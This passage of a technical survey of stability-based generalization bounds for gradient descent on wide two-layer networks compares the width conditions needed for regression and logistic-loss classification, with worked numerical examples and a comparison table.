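
When the model can fit the data perfectly, the first term vanishes and the population loss is at most ρ/(2μ) times the training loss. Overfitting would then be impossible, and training longer could only help.

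The PL condition excludes the separate valleys that make full-batch gradient descent unstable on general nonconvex losses. Charles and Papailiopoulos showed this instability in a model with a single weight w and output w²x² + wx. For every n and every step size up to 1, there are two datasets that differ in one example and lead gradient descent, from suitable starting points, into different valleys. The two losses differ by at least 1/2 at some test point. A linear model has no such valleys, because its minimizers form a single flat set.

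### The smallest eigenvalue

For wide networks, μ shrinks as n grows, which cancels the n in the denominator of the PL bounds, as Richards and Kuzborskij pointed out. Bartlett and colleagues show that for standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least of order d with high probability, if the network is wide enough and n grows no faster than a power of d. This eigenvalue is also at most the average diagonal entry of K, which is of order d, so μ is of order d/n. When n is at least d, the largest eigenvalue of K/n stays of order 1, so the condition number (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest) is of order n/d.

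For example, if d = 100 and we ignore constant factors, μ is 0.01 with 10,000 examples and 0.0001 with a million. In both cases 1/(μn) is 0.01, so a hundred times more data does not improve the bound.

The factor G² makes the result worse. Suppose all features have length B and no prediction error exceeds r, so that G = Br. The average diagonal entry of K is B², so μn, the smallest eigenvalue of K, is at most B². The bound 2G²/(μn) is then at least 2r², while the loss at the worst point is ½r², a quarter of that. So whenever the n features are linearly independent and equally long, the PL bound is larger than any loss it could be used to control, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

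The same inequality rules out the condition in Lei and Ying's theorem. The loss on each example has smoothness constant ρ = B², so ρ ≤ μn/4 would require B² ≤ B²/4. The condition can hold when n is much larger than the number of dimensions the features span. The examples then determine the weights in those dimensions many times over, so we should expect a perfect fit to generalize. In an experiment on the raw inputs of a standard dataset, Lei and Ying found that the condition failed for small subsets but held easily for large ones. A wide network with independent features resembles the small subsets.

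*Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n^2)* (2024) proves high-probability excess risk bounds as small as order log²n/n² for smooth, Lipschitz losses under the PL condition. This rate holds when the PL constant μ stays fixed as n grows, so it does not carry over to wide networks, where μ falls like d/n.

PL bounds are this loose because they assume every perturbation lies in the flattest direction. Gradient descent needs a training time of at least order 1/μ, or n/d, to converge in that direction. Before then, ηT is the smaller of the two upper bounds. A useful bound for longer training must depend on the labels, as the kernel bound of Arora and colleagues does through yᵀK⁻¹y.

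### Minimum-norm interpolants

With small enough steps, gradient descent on the linear model converges to the interpolant closest to w₀, called the minimum-norm interpolant. Its training loss is zero, so its generalization gap equals its population loss, and any useful stability bound must also bound that loss.

We can calculate exactly how far this interpolant moves when one example is removed. Both interpolants, with and without example i, fit the other n − 1 examples, so their difference is perpendicular to the features of those examples. It therefore points along the part of φᵢ that is perpendicular to them. If that part has length hᵢ, and eᵢ is the error at xᵢ of the interpolant trained without it, the distance between the two sets of weights is

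|eᵢ|/hᵢ, where hᵢ² = 1/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

An example moves the weights far if the other examples predict its label badly, or if its feature is almost a linear combination of theirs. The smallest eigenvalue of K gives only a worst-case bound, because hᵢ² is never smaller than that eigenvalue.

Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, bounded the same distance by

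‖K^(1/2)‖ · ‖K⁻¹‖ · cond(K) · ‖y‖

where cond(K) is the condition number and the norms of the matrices are their largest eigenvalues. Their bound on the excess risk uses this distance, so it worsens as the condition number grows. For a Gaussian kernel on random data, the condition number peaks when n equals d and falls on either side. The authors connect this peak to double descent, the pattern in which test error rises as a model approaches the point where it can just fit the data and then falls again beyond it.

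The bound does not give a rate in n, however, because ‖y‖ usually grows like √n. Suppose the features are orthonormal and the labels are ±1. Then K is the identity matrix, which has the best possible condition number, 1. The bound is √n, or 100 for 10,000 examples, while the exact distance is 1. Even with perfect conditioning, the interpolant learns nothing useful, because no example helps to predict the label of another. It returns 0 for every input whose feature is perpendicular to all the training features.

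Rangamani and colleagues also show that, among interpolants, the one with minimum norm minimizes their stability bound. In their kernel theorem, this comparison is trivial if K is invertible, because only one combination of the kernel functions at the training points fits the data. It is not trivial for linear regression, where adding any vector perpendicular to the inputs gives another interpolant. In their simulations of linear regression with 200 examples in 1,000 dimensions and no label noise, the test error rose as they moved away from the minimum-norm solution.

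Minimizing an upper bound does not prove their conclusion that the minimum-norm interpolant has the best test error. In the simulation, the true weight vector also fits every label, and its test error is zero. The minimum-norm solution recovers only the part of that vector in the 200-dimensional span of the inputs, so on average it misses 80% of the vector's squared length.

Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, derive a stability bound that depends on the kernel in a similar way, through the speed of training. They mainly study networks whose weights keep fluctuating, and define stability using the long-run average of the loss. In the special case of linearized training, the weights converge and this definition reduces to uniform stability. They write each step as w_{t+1} = A w_t + b. The smallest eigenvalue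 of K sets the speed of convergence, and its inverse enters their stability bound, so slower convergence gives a weaker guarantee. Their stated condition for convergence, that A has norm below 1, fails when there are more weights than examples, because A leaves directions outside the span of the features unchanged. Gradient descent stays within that span, where it still converges.

The same analysis applies to a real network if its final weights always lie within ε of the linear model's, but the bound on uniform stability grows by 2Gε. This extra term is harmless only if ε is no larger than about GηT/n, the order of the distance that the linear analysis bounds. A network can need enormous width to stay close to the linear model. Bartlett and colleagues' error bound for the linear approximation vanishes only when the width m is much larger than n⁵/d⁴, although they do not expect this condition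 to be tight. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, n⁵/d⁴ is a trillion neurons. With the output scaling of lazy training, their condition is only that md be much larger than n log n, which here means m well above 900.

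## Why does width keep gradient descent stable, and how much does regression need?

A network of finite width has a nonconvex training loss, and wherever that loss curves downward, a gradient step can push two training runs apart. A larger width m limits this effect because the downward curvature is only of order 1/√m. The two runs stay close if the expansion compounded over T steps remains below a constant factor. This holds when m exceeds some power of the training time ηT, and successive proofs for regression have lowered that power.

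### The curvature of a two-layer network

Each weight vector wⱼ affects the output f(w, x) only through its own neuron. Differentiating the output with respect to the weights of two different neurons therefore gives zero, so the Hessian of f is block-diagonal. Its j-th block is

(aⱼ/√m) σ″(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) xxᵀ

The norm of a block-diagonal matrix equals the norm of its largest block, so the Hessian of f has norm at most B₂R²/√m. The gradient of f also has m blocks with a factor 1/√m, but their squared norms add up, so its norm can reach B₁R at any width. Widening the network therefore reduces its curvature without reducing its gradient.

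For the squared loss, the Hessian on one example is

∇²ℓ = ∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f

The first term has no negative eigenvalues, so all downward curvature comes from the second. Averaging over the sample gives

λ_min(∇²L_S(w)) ≥ −(B₂R²/√m) · (1/n) Σᵢ |f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ|

where λ_min denotes the smallest eigenvalue. With the logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output takes the place of f − y. That derivative never exceeds 1 in size, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least −B₂R²/√m everywhere.

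The errors of the squared loss have no such limit, but they change slowly with the weights. Moving from w̃ to w changes each output by at most B₁R‖w − w̃‖, and the average error at w̃ is at most √(2L_S(w̃)). Hence

λ_min(∇²L_S(w)) ≥ −(B₂R²/√m) · (√(2L_S(w̃)) + B₁R‖w − w̃‖)

A loss is weakly convex with parameter ε if its Hessian has no eigenvalue below −ε. To see how ε limits the expansiveness of a gradient step, take two weight vectors u and v and let M be the average Hessian on the segment between them. The gradients at u and v differ by M(u − v), so one step turns the difference u − v into

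(I − ηM)(u − v)

If the eigenvalues of M lie between −ε and ρ, and η ≤ 1/ρ, then those of I − ηM lie between 0 and 1 + ηε. The step therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ηε, whereas smoothness alone gives a bound of 1 + ηρ. In the earlier example with η = 0.5 and 200 steps, smoothness allowed the distance to grow by a factor of 10³⁵. For the logistic loss with m = 10,000 and B₂ = R = 1, ε is 0.01, so the distance grows over those 200 steps by a factor of at most 1.005²⁰⁰, or about 2.7.

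### Losses with bounded gradients

Richards and Rabbat (2021), in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses*, based a stability bound on this idea. They assume that the loss on each example is Lipschitz with constant G, as the logistic loss is. If d_t is the distance between the two runs after t steps, then

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + ηε) d_t + 2ηG/n

The runs start together, so unrolling this recursion gives

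d_T ≤ (2ηG/n) · [1 + (1 + ηε) + … + (1 + ηε)^(T−1)] ≤ (2GηT/n) · e^(εηT)

and the expected gap is at most 2G²ηT/n times e^(εηT). (Their factor per step is 1/√(1 − 2ηε), which agrees with 1 + ηε to first order.) Setting ε to zero recovers the convex bound.

The exponential costs at most a factor of e if ε ≤ 1/(ηT). With ε = B₂R²/√m, this means

m ≥ (B₂R²ηT)²

A width of order (ηT)² therefore gives a generalization gap of order ηT/n with a constant step size. Hardt and colleagues, who assumed only smoothness, needed step sizes that shrink like 1/t.

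The constant in this condition depends on how the inputs are spread. Richards and Rabbat replace R² with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. If the inputs have norm R and spread evenly over d directions, that eigenvalue is R²/d, and the required width falls by a factor of d². However, the eigenvalues of K/n are at most B₁² times this eigenvalue, so training may also need d times as long to reduce the error equally, which would cancel the saving in width.

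A similar caution applies to the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Richards and Rabbat also consider 1/mᶜ with c between 1/2 and 1. In the linearized model, a larger c needs more width for the same training progress, even though it weakens the width condition at a fixed training time. The weaker condition, m ≥ (ηT)^(1/c), follows from curvature of order 1/mᶜ. But a larger c also shrinks the kernel by a factor of m^(2c−1), so the training time has to grow by that factor. If τ is the training time that would suffice at c = 1/2, the condition becomes m ≥ τ^(1/(1−c)), which is τ² at c = 1/2 and τ⁴ at c = 3/4. In their experiments on three classification datasets, larger values of c did require more iterations, so they tested only values up to 0.65.

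When training also changes the output weights, the interaction between the layers adds curvature of order 1/√m. The curvature from the hidden layer is also multiplied by the largest output weight, which can be arbitrarily large. Richards and Rabbat therefore assume weak convexity only at the points that gradient descent visits. This leaves terms of higher order in the distance between the runs, and controlling them requires a large sample. With step sizes that shrink like t^(−3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, their analysis allows a number of steps proportional to n and gives an excess risk bound of order n^(−1/4).

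If weak convexity holds everywhere, they obtain a better rate of 1/√n at ηT = √n. Their bound on the excess risk, for a step chosen at random, contains the gap, an optimization error of order 1/(ηT), and a further term of order

ε · (ηT + ‖w₀ − w*‖²)

where w* minimizes the population loss. The extra term comes from a quadratic penalty that they add in the proof to make the loss convex. If the distance to w* stays bounded, this term is no larger than 1/(ηT) when ε is of order 1/(ηT)², which requires a width of order (ηT)⁴. The gap alone needs only (ηT)².

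### The squared loss

The squared loss used in regression lacks both properties that made the previous proof simple. It has no useful Lipschitz constant G. Its curvature also grows with the error, and weights between those of the two runs may give larger errors than either run does. Richards and Kuzborskij solved both problems for full-batch gradient descent with fixed output weights.

Besides the earlier bounds on the activation, inputs and labels, they assume that the loss at the initial weights is at most C₀ on every example and that the step size satisfies η ≤ 1/(2ρ), where ρ is the smoothness constant of the squared loss. For tanh with R = C = 1, the limit on η allows step sizes up to about 0.28 in any wide network, regardless of sample size or training time.

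The first part of the proof limits how far the weights travel. With this step size, each step lowers the training loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L_S(w_t)‖². The loss cannot fall below zero, so the squared gradient norms along the whole path add up to at most 2L_S(w₀)/η. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

‖w_t − w₀‖ ≤ √(2ηt L_S(w₀))

Both runs start at w₀, so the distance between them is at most 2√(2ηTC₀). Training has also not increased the average error at either run's weights. The curvature bound for points between the runs therefore yields an ε of order √(ηT/m), once ηT is at least 1. As before, the expansions do not compound if ε ≤ 1/(ηT), and this now requires

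√(ηT/m) ≤ 1/(ηT), or m ≥ (ηT)³

up to constants. The extra power of ηT, compared with losses that have bounded gradients, comes entirely from the possibility that errors grow between the two runs. In a small simulation by Richards and Kuzborskij, the gradients were nearly monotone, as low curvature of this kind would imply.

To handle the unbounded gradients, they follow the squared distance between the runs. For any a and b, (a + b)² ≤ (1 + 1/T)a² + (1 + T)b². Applying this to the shared examples and the replaced one gives

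d²_{t+1} ≤ (1 + 1/T)(1 + ηε)² d²_t + (2η²(1 + T)/n²) · (‖∇ℓ(w_t; zᵢ)‖² + ‖∇ℓ(w_t⁽ⁱ⁾; z′ᵢ)‖²)

Over T steps, the factors 1 + 1/T multiply to less than e, and the factors (1 + ηε)² to at most e². The gradient of the squared loss is (f − y)∇f, so its squared norm is at most 2B₁²R² times the loss itself. In each run the gradient belongs to an example in that run's own training sample, and exchanging the names of zᵢ and z′ᵢ shows that the two losses have the same expectation. Averaging over i turns them into the training loss:

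Δ² ≤ const · (η²T/n²) · Σ_{t<T} E L_S(w_t)

It remains to insert this bound on the on-average model stability into the smooth conversion, Δ√(2ρ E L_S(w_T)) + (ρ/2)Δ². The training loss never rises, so its final value is at most its average over the path. The result is

E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] ≤ b · (η/n + η²T/n²) · Σ_{t<T} E L_S(w_t)

where b depends only on B₁ and R. If L̄ is the average training loss over the T steps, the right side equals b · (ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n) · L̄. Compared with the convex bound 2G²ηT/n, the average training loss has replaced the squared Lipschitz constant. A network that fits its data quickly therefore gets a smaller bound than one that fits slowly over the same training time.

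However, the constant b is large, about 640 when B₁ = R = 1. For n = 10,000, ηT = 100 and an average training loss of 0.02, the factor (ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n) · L̄ is only 0.0002, but multiplying it by b gives a bound of 0.13.

### From the gap to the population loss

This bound is useful only if gradient descent actually reduces the training loss. On a convex loss, the standard argument compares the weights w_t with any fixed reference v. The loss at v lies above the tangent at w_t, which gives

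L_S(w_t) ≤ L_S(v) − ⟨∇L_S(w_t), v − w_t⟩

On a weakly convex loss, the inequality holds after adding (ε/2)‖v − w_t‖² to the right side, where ε now bounds the curvature between w_t and v. The inner product combines with the decrease in loss at each step to give

(1/(2η)) · (‖v − w_t‖² − ‖v − w_{t+1}‖²)

When we average over t, consecutive terms cancel and at most ‖v − w₀‖²/(2ηT) is left. Since ε grows with the distance from w_t to v, the additional term is of order ‖v − w_t‖³/√m. The distance is at most ‖v − w₀‖ + √(2ηTC₀), so up to constants

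L̄ ≤ L_S(v) + ‖v − w₀‖²/(ηT) + ‖v − w₀‖³/√m + (ηT)^(3/2)/√m

The last term explains why Richards and Kuzborskij need more width for this part. For the gap, curvature matters only through the compounded expansion, and ε ≤ 1/(ηT) keeps that below a constant. Here curvature adds an error of order ε · ηT directly to the training loss. To make this error no larger than 1/(ηT), ε must be at most 1/(ηT)². With ε of order √(ηT/m), the condition becomes

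m ≥ (ηT)⁵

At ηT = 100 and m = (ηT)³ = 10⁶, the last term would be 1, as large as the loss of an untrained network. It falls to 1/(ηT) = 0.01 only at m = 10¹⁰.

At that width, the average training loss is bounded by what Richards and Kuzborskij call the oracle term:

Q = min over v of { L_S(v) + const · ‖v − w₀‖²/(ηT) }

The expression in braces resembles ridge regression, with a penalty that weakens as training continues. Gradient descent does not compute this minimum, and v appears only in the proof. Their two main results, for some constant c that does not depend on n, η or T, are

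- gap: E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] ≤ c · (ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n) · E Q
- population loss: E L(w_T) ≤ (1 + c · (ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n)) · E Q

If some weights ŵ fit every training label, choosing v = ŵ shows that Q is at most of order ‖ŵ − w₀‖²/(ηT). As long as ηT ≤ n, the gap is then at most of order ‖ŵ − w₀‖²/n, which does not depend on the training time. If the squared distance is 25 and n = 10,000, this is 0.0025 up to constants, whether ηT is 100 or 10,000. Increasing ηT from 100 to 10,000 still lowers the bound on the population loss from 0.25 to 0.0025, but it raises the required width from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ neurons.

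Richards and Kuzborskij describe this as a trade-off between width and speed. With a constant step size and T = n^α steps, for some α between 0 and 1, a width of order n^(5α) gives a population loss of order ‖ŵ − w₀‖²/n^α. The theorem also holds for any initial weights, whereas kernel proofs usually need random ones to ensure that K is invertible.

### Kernel norms and noisy labels

The oracle term depends on the labels, which the PL bounds for linearized networks failed to do in a useful way. To make the dependence explicit, Richards and Kuzborskij choose v as the minimum-norm solution of the linearized problem. Suppose for simplicity that the initial outputs are zero. Then v is w₀ plus a combination of the features φⱼ = ∇f(w₀, xⱼ) with coefficients K⁻¹y, and its squared distance from w₀ is

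‖v − w₀‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y

By the earlier bound on the linearization error, the real network's training loss at v is at most of order (yᵀK⁻¹y)²/m. At the required width this is negligible, and the oracle term is at most of order yᵀK⁻¹y/(ηT). For ηT = n, the population loss is therefore of order

yᵀK⁻¹y/n

Arora and colleagues had earlier obtained a bound with the square root of this quantity by showing that the network stays close to a kernel machine throughout training. The bound without the root is smaller whenever the quantity is below 1, but it holds only in expectation over samples, while theirs holds with high probability.

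The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of the squared components of the labels along the eigenvectors of K, each divided by its eigenvalue. It is therefore small when the labels lie along the leading eigenvectors. For the kernel of 512 handwritten digits described earlier, if the labels have mean square 1 and lie entirely along the first eigenvector, yᵀK⁻¹y/n is 0.043. If they lie entirely along the third, it is 2.5, and the bound is useless.

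The bound is also useless for random labels, as it should be. For independent labels of ±1, the expected value of yᵀK⁻¹y is the trace of K⁻¹, which is at least n/(B₁R)². With B₁ = R = 1, the bound is at least 1 on average, which exceeds the loss of 1/2 for a network that outputs zero.

Noisy labels combine both cases, a learnable part and a random part. Fitting them exactly makes yᵀK⁻¹y of order n or more, so interpolation gives no guarantee. Early stopping avoids this problem because the reference v does not have to fit the noise. Richards and Kuzborskij take v = w*, the weights with the smallest population loss. These weights do not depend on the sample, so their expected training loss equals L(w*), which is the noise level if the network can represent the true function. For ηT ≤ n and up to constants, their theorem becomes

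E L(w_T) − L(w*) ≤ (ηT/n) · L(w*) + ‖w* − w₀‖²/(ηT)

Longer training increases the first term and decreases the second. With n = 10,000, L(w*) = 0.1, ‖w* − w₀‖² = 4 and constants ignored, the right side is 0.041 at ηT = 100, falls to a minimum of about 0.013 at ηT = 632, and rises to 0.1 at ηT = 10,000. Stopping at ηT = n therefore guarantees only an excess risk about as large as the noise level. If T = n^α with α strictly between 0 and 1, both terms go to zero as n grows, and α = 1/2 makes both of order 1/√n.

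This consistency result assumes that ‖w* − w₀‖ stays bounded as n grows. The width m has to grow with n, but the squared movements of all m neurons must have a bounded sum, so a typical neuron can move only about 1/√m. The theorem therefore covers functions that a wide network can represent with small changes to each neuron, the same kind that the linearized network can learn.

### How far two runs really separate

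The proof of Richards and Kuzborskij bounds the distance between the two runs by adding their distances from w₀. This would be equally valid for two runs on completely different datasets. Lei and colleagues use the fact that the samples share n − 1 examples and obtain

‖w_t − w_t⁽ⁱ⁾‖ ≤ const · (ηT)^(3/2)/n

The proof is by induction. If the bound holds up to step t, the curvature between the runs has been small so far, and the expansions have not compounded. The distance at step t + 1 is then at most a constant times the sum of the perturbations from the replaced example. Each perturbation is of order η/n times the norm of the gradient on a single example. This norm can grow like √(ηT), even while the average training loss falls, because the weights may move that far. Adding T such terms gives (ηT)^(3/2)/n, which completes the induction.

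For n = 10,000 and ηT = 100, the new bound is 0.1 and the old one is 10, constants aside. The curvature between the runs is now of order (1 + (ηT)^(3/2)/n)/√m. Requiring this to be at most 1/(ηT) gives the width condition

m ≥ (ηT)⁵/n² + (ηT)²

up to constants. The second term is the larger one until ηT reaches n^(2/3), or about 464 for n = 10,000. Up to that point, regression needs no more width for a small gap than a loss with bounded gradients does. At ηT = n the condition returns to (ηT)³.

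The first term seems avoidable. Both runs have bounded average errors on the examples they share. Along the segment between the runs, the network's output departs from a straight line by at most B₂R²/(8√m) times the squared distance between them, and that squared distance is at most 8ηTC₀. Once m is of order (ηT)², the average error along the segment is therefore bounded by a constant, and the curvature is of order 1/√m. A width of order (ηT)² is then enough to bound the gap at any training time.

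Lei and colleagues also improve the second half of the argument. Their reference v̄ minimizes L(v) + ‖v − w₀‖²/(ηT), so it does not depend on the sample. The aim is again to control the cubic term ‖v̄ − w_t‖³/√m. They bound one of its three factors by √(ηT), as before, but bound the expected square of the distance more carefully. Rearranging the optimization inequality gives, up to constants,

E‖w_t − v̄‖² ≤ ηt · (L(v̄) − average of E L_S(w_s) over s < t) + ‖v̄ − w₀‖²

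Gradient descent can therefore move far from v̄ only by fitting the sample better than v̄ does. They assume that no earlier step has a lower expected population loss than v̄. (If one does, gradient descent has already found weights as good as the reference.) Any advantage in training loss is then at most the generalization gap, which the stability bound controls. The expected squared distance becomes

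(ηT)² L̄/n + ‖v̄ − w₀‖²

up to constants. At ηT = √n and with v̄ at a bounded distance, this stays bounded, whereas the previous estimate grew like ηT. The error from curvature is then of order √(ηT/m), and it is no larger than 1/(ηT) once m ≥ (ηT)³. This replaces the fifth power in the condition for the population loss.

The resulting excess risk is of order

(ηT/n) · L(w*) + Λ, where Λ = min over v of { L(v) − L(w*) + ‖v − w₀‖²/(ηT) }

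Λ measures how well weights close to w₀ can do. Lei and colleagues assume it falls at least as fast as (ηT)^(−α) for some α between 0 and 1. The best case, α = 1, holds if w* lies at a bounded distance from w₀. The excess risk is then of order 1/√n at ηT = √n, with a width of order n^(3/2), whereas the earlier theorem would require a width of order n^(5/2). For α = 1/2, the best balance is ηT = n^(2/3), which gives a slower rate of n^(−1/3) and requires a width of order n². If L(w*) = 0, the first term disappears, and training until ηT = n gives a rate of n^(−α) with a width of order n³.

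Stochastic gradient descent achieves the same rates at the same order of width, but its proof needs a different way to bound how far the weights move, because a step on one random example may raise the training loss. The curvature on a single example also depends on that example's error, which can be much larger than the average. Lei and colleagues show by induction that the weights stay within order √(ηT) of w₀ when the width m is at least of order (ηT)³. Their bound covers the population loss averaged over all steps, not the loss at the last step.

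Stochastic gradient descent reduces the computation needed for training. For α = 1, it takes about n steps with a step size of order 1/√n, and each step needs one gradient. Full-batch gradient descent takes only about √n steps with a constant step size, but each step needs n gradients. With 10,000 examples, stochastic gradient descent needs about 10,000 gradient evaluations, while full-batch gradient descent needs about a million.

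### The conditions compared

The table below omits all constants. Its last two columns use n = 10,000 and ηT = 100. This training time equals √n, which balances the two parts of the excess risk when α = 1.

| Source | Loss | Bounded quantity | Width condition | Neurons at ηT = 100 | Longest ηT at m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Rabbat | Lipschitz | gap | (ηT)² | 10,000 | 100 |
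| Richards and Kuzborskij | squared | gap, given the training losses | (ηT)³ | 1 million | 22 |
| Richards and Kuzborskij | squared | gap and population loss, through the oracle term | (ηT)⁵ | 10 billion | 6 |
| Lei and colleagues | squared | gap, given the training losses | (ηT)⁵/n² + (ηT)² | 10,100 | 99 |
| Lei and colleagues | squared | excess risk | (ηT)³ | 1 million | 22 |

Constants change these numbers considerably. For tanh with R = C = C₀ = 1 and the largest allowed step size, the explicit gap condition of Richards and Kuzborskij requires about 1.5 billion neurons at ηT = 100, while that of Lei and colleagues requires about 1.1 million. The theorem of Lei and colleagues also has a smaller constant in the gap bound. In the earlier example with an average training loss of 0.02, it lowers the bound from 0.13 to 0.004.

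The last column of the table shows the same conditions as limits on training time. For a network of fixed width, the guarantee holds only up to some value of ηT, even if the labels contain no noise and longer training would help. Richards and Kuzborskij consider this a limitation for noiseless problems, where one would like ηT to grow without limit while n stays fixed.

Lei and colleagues place their result outside the NTK regime because their step size does not shrink as m or n grows. Whether the step size must shrink depends on how the loss is scaled. For a loss averaged over the examples, the largest eigenvalue of K/n is at most B₁²R², so gradient descent on the linearized network can also use a constant step size. When the expected squared distance from w₀ stays bounded, as it does at ηT = √n and α = 1, the linearization error is of order 1/√m. With ηT = 100 and (ηT)³ neurons, 1/√m is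 0.001, so the network is almost linear in its weights.

The gap conditions, which require width of order (ηT)², are less restrictive. At this width, the linearization error can remain of constant order if the squared distance from w₀ grows like ηT, the most the proofs allow. Two runs can therefore stay close to each other even when neither stays close to its linearization.

The curvature is proportional to the current error, which falls during training, but all these regression proofs bound the average error by its initial size. For classification, Taheri and Thrampoulidis use a curvature bound that shrinks with the loss, which lowers the required width much further.

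## Why does classification need so much less width?

With the logistic loss, the downward curvature of the training loss shrinks in proportion to the loss, so the problem becomes nearly convex as the loss falls. Taheri and Thrampoulidis used this fact to show that it is enough for the width to grow with a power of the logarithm of the training time, rather than a power of the training time itself. Their result applies to data that the network can classify with a margin.

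### The slope of the logistic loss

For an example with label y, let s = y·f(w, x), which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its derivative with respect to s has size 1/(1 + e^s). If a = e^(−s), the loss is log(1 + a) and the derivative has size a/(1 + a), which is at most log(1 + a) for every a ≥ 0. The size of the derivative therefore never exceeds the loss. At s = 5 both are about 0.0067. When the squared loss has that value, its derivative has size √(2 · 0.0067), or about 0.12, which is 17 times as large.

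Two properties of the network follow. The first concerns the gradient on a single example:

‖∇ℓ(w; z)‖ ≤ B₁R · ℓ(w; z)

The self-bounding property of smooth losses gave only a gradient of order √ℓ, which is much weaker for well-fitted examples. The second property concerns the curvature. The earlier curvature bound for the logistic loss used only the fact that the derivative never exceeds 1. Bounding the derivative by the loss instead gives

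λ_min(∇²L_S(w)) ≥ −θ · L_S(w), where θ = B₂R²/√m

Taheri and Thrampoulidis call this self-bounded weak convexity. With m = 10,000 and B₂ = R = 1, the smallest eigenvalue is at least −0.0069 for an untrained network that outputs zero, and at least −0.00001 once the training loss has fallen to 0.001.

*Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (Schliserman and Koren, 2022) had already derived stability bounds for losses with this kind of slope in linear classification and other convex problems. The PL condition can't be used instead if the training loss can approach zero. It requires ‖∇L_S‖² ≥ 2μL_S, but the gradient property implies ‖∇L_S‖² ≤ B₁²R²L_S², which is smaller than 2μL_S once the loss is low enough.

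### The loss between two nearby weight vectors

As in regression, the proof needs a curvature bound on the whole segment between two weight vectors, where the loss could be much higher than at either end. A property called local quasi-convexity rules this out for nearby points. If ‖w − w′‖ ≤ r and θr² < 2, then every point u on the segment between w and w′ satisfies

L_S(u) ≤ max{L_S(w), L_S(w′)} / (1 − θr²/2)

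The proof looks at the point w̄ on the segment where the loss is largest.

1. If w̄ is an endpoint, there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise the slope along the segment is zero at w̄, so the Taylor expansion from w̄ to w has no first-order term. The curvature bound then gives L_S(w) ≥ L_S(w̄) − (θ/2) · L_S(u) · ‖w − w̄‖² for some point u between them.
3. The loss at u is at most L_S(w̄), and the distance is at most r. Therefore L_S(w) ≥ (1 − θr²/2) · L_S(w̄), and dividing gives the claim.

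The loss on the segment is at most twice the larger endpoint value if θr² ≤ 1, which means

√m ≥ B₂R²r²

This inequality requires the width m to grow with the fourth power of r, the largest distance that the proof has to cover. For example, with m = 10,000 and B₂ = R = 1, r can be at most 10. In the regression proofs, the only general limit on the distance was of order √(ηT), so the fourth power alone would require a width of order (ηT)². For classification, r can grow as slowly as log T.

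### Training loss without a large curvature error

The training-loss proof again compares gradient descent with fixed reference weights v. The error that negative curvature adds at step t is now at most

(θ/2) · ‖v − w_t‖² · (the largest loss between w_t and v)

If √m ≥ 2B₂R²‖v − w_t‖², then θ‖v − w_t‖² is at most 1/2, the quasi-convexity factor is at most 4/3, and the error is at most a third of L_S(w_t) + L_S(v). Both losses already appear in the comparison, so the error changes only the constants. In regression, the curvature error was a separate term that grew with training time, and making it small required a width of (ηT)³ or even (ηT)⁵.

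An induction over the steps keeps w_t within 3‖v − w₀‖ of v, and therefore within 4‖v − w₀‖ of w₀. For √m ≥ 18B₂R²‖v − w₀‖², the result is

(1/T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} L_S(w_t) ≤ 2L_S(v) + 5‖v − w₀‖²/(2ηT)

The step size may be at most 1/(B₁²R² + B₂R²/√m), which ensures that no step raises the training loss. The reference must also fit the data well enough that ηT · L_S(v) ≤ ‖v − w₀‖², and ηL_S(w₀) must not exceed ‖v − w₀‖² either. Multiplying the result by ηT then gives

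η Σ_{t=1}^{T} L_S(w_t) ≤ 4.5‖v − w₀‖²

A squared distance thus bounds the total training loss over all T steps. Training time affects this bound only indirectly, because a longer run needs a reference with a lower loss, which may be farther away.

### The stability recursion

Taheri and Thrampoulidis measure stability by deleting a training example instead of replacing it. Let w_t⁻ⁱ be the weights after t steps of training without example i, and let d_t = ‖w_t − w_t⁻ⁱ‖. Replacing an example amounts to one deletion and one addition, so the expected gap is at most 2B₁R times the average of E[d_T] over i.

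At each step the distance obeys

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + 2ηθM_t) d_t + (ηB₁R/n) · ℓ(w_t; zᵢ)

where M_t is the larger of the losses at w_t and w_t⁻ⁱ on the n − 1 shared examples, still divided by n. The factor 2 comes from local quasi-convexity. The last term bounds the gradient of the deleted example by its own loss, so an example that the network already classifies confidently hardly separates the runs.

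The runs start together. Unrolling the recursion and averaging over i gives

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖w_T − w_T⁻ⁱ‖ ≤ e^A · (ηB₁R/n) · Σ_{t<T} L_S(w_t)

Here A is an upper bound on the accumulated expansion 2ηθ Σ M_t. The training-loss bound applies to both runs, and M_t is at most the sum of their losses, so we can take

A = 18B₂R²‖v − w₀‖²/√m

In Richards and Rabbat's analysis, where the curvature bound stays constant during training, the corresponding exponent is B₂R²ηT/√m. The difference is large for long runs. With η = 0.5, θ = 0.01 and a training loss of 1/t at step t in both runs, the expansion factors 1 + 2ηθ/t multiply to about 1.15 over a million steps. A constant factor of 1 + ηθ = 1.005 would compound to about 10²¹⁶⁶.

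The squared loss would not give the same saving, because its curvature follows the average error, which can be as large as √(2L_S). If the training loss falls like 1/t, the losses over T steps add up to about log T, but their square roots add up to about 2√T.

The final width condition comes from local quasi-convexity, not from the accumulated expansion. Each run stays within 4‖v − w₀‖ of w₀, so the two runs are at most 8‖v − w₀‖ apart, and local quasi-convexity at this distance requires √m ≥ 64B₂R²‖v − w₀‖². At that width, A is at most 0.28. The constant 64 is larger than necessary. Deleting an example moves the weights by at most ηB₁R/n per step, so for ηT ≤ n the two runs stay within a small multiple of B₁R of each other. If an induction used this bound, the training-loss argument, whose constant is 18, would determine the width instead, and the required m would fall by a factor of about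 13.

### The theorem in terms of distance

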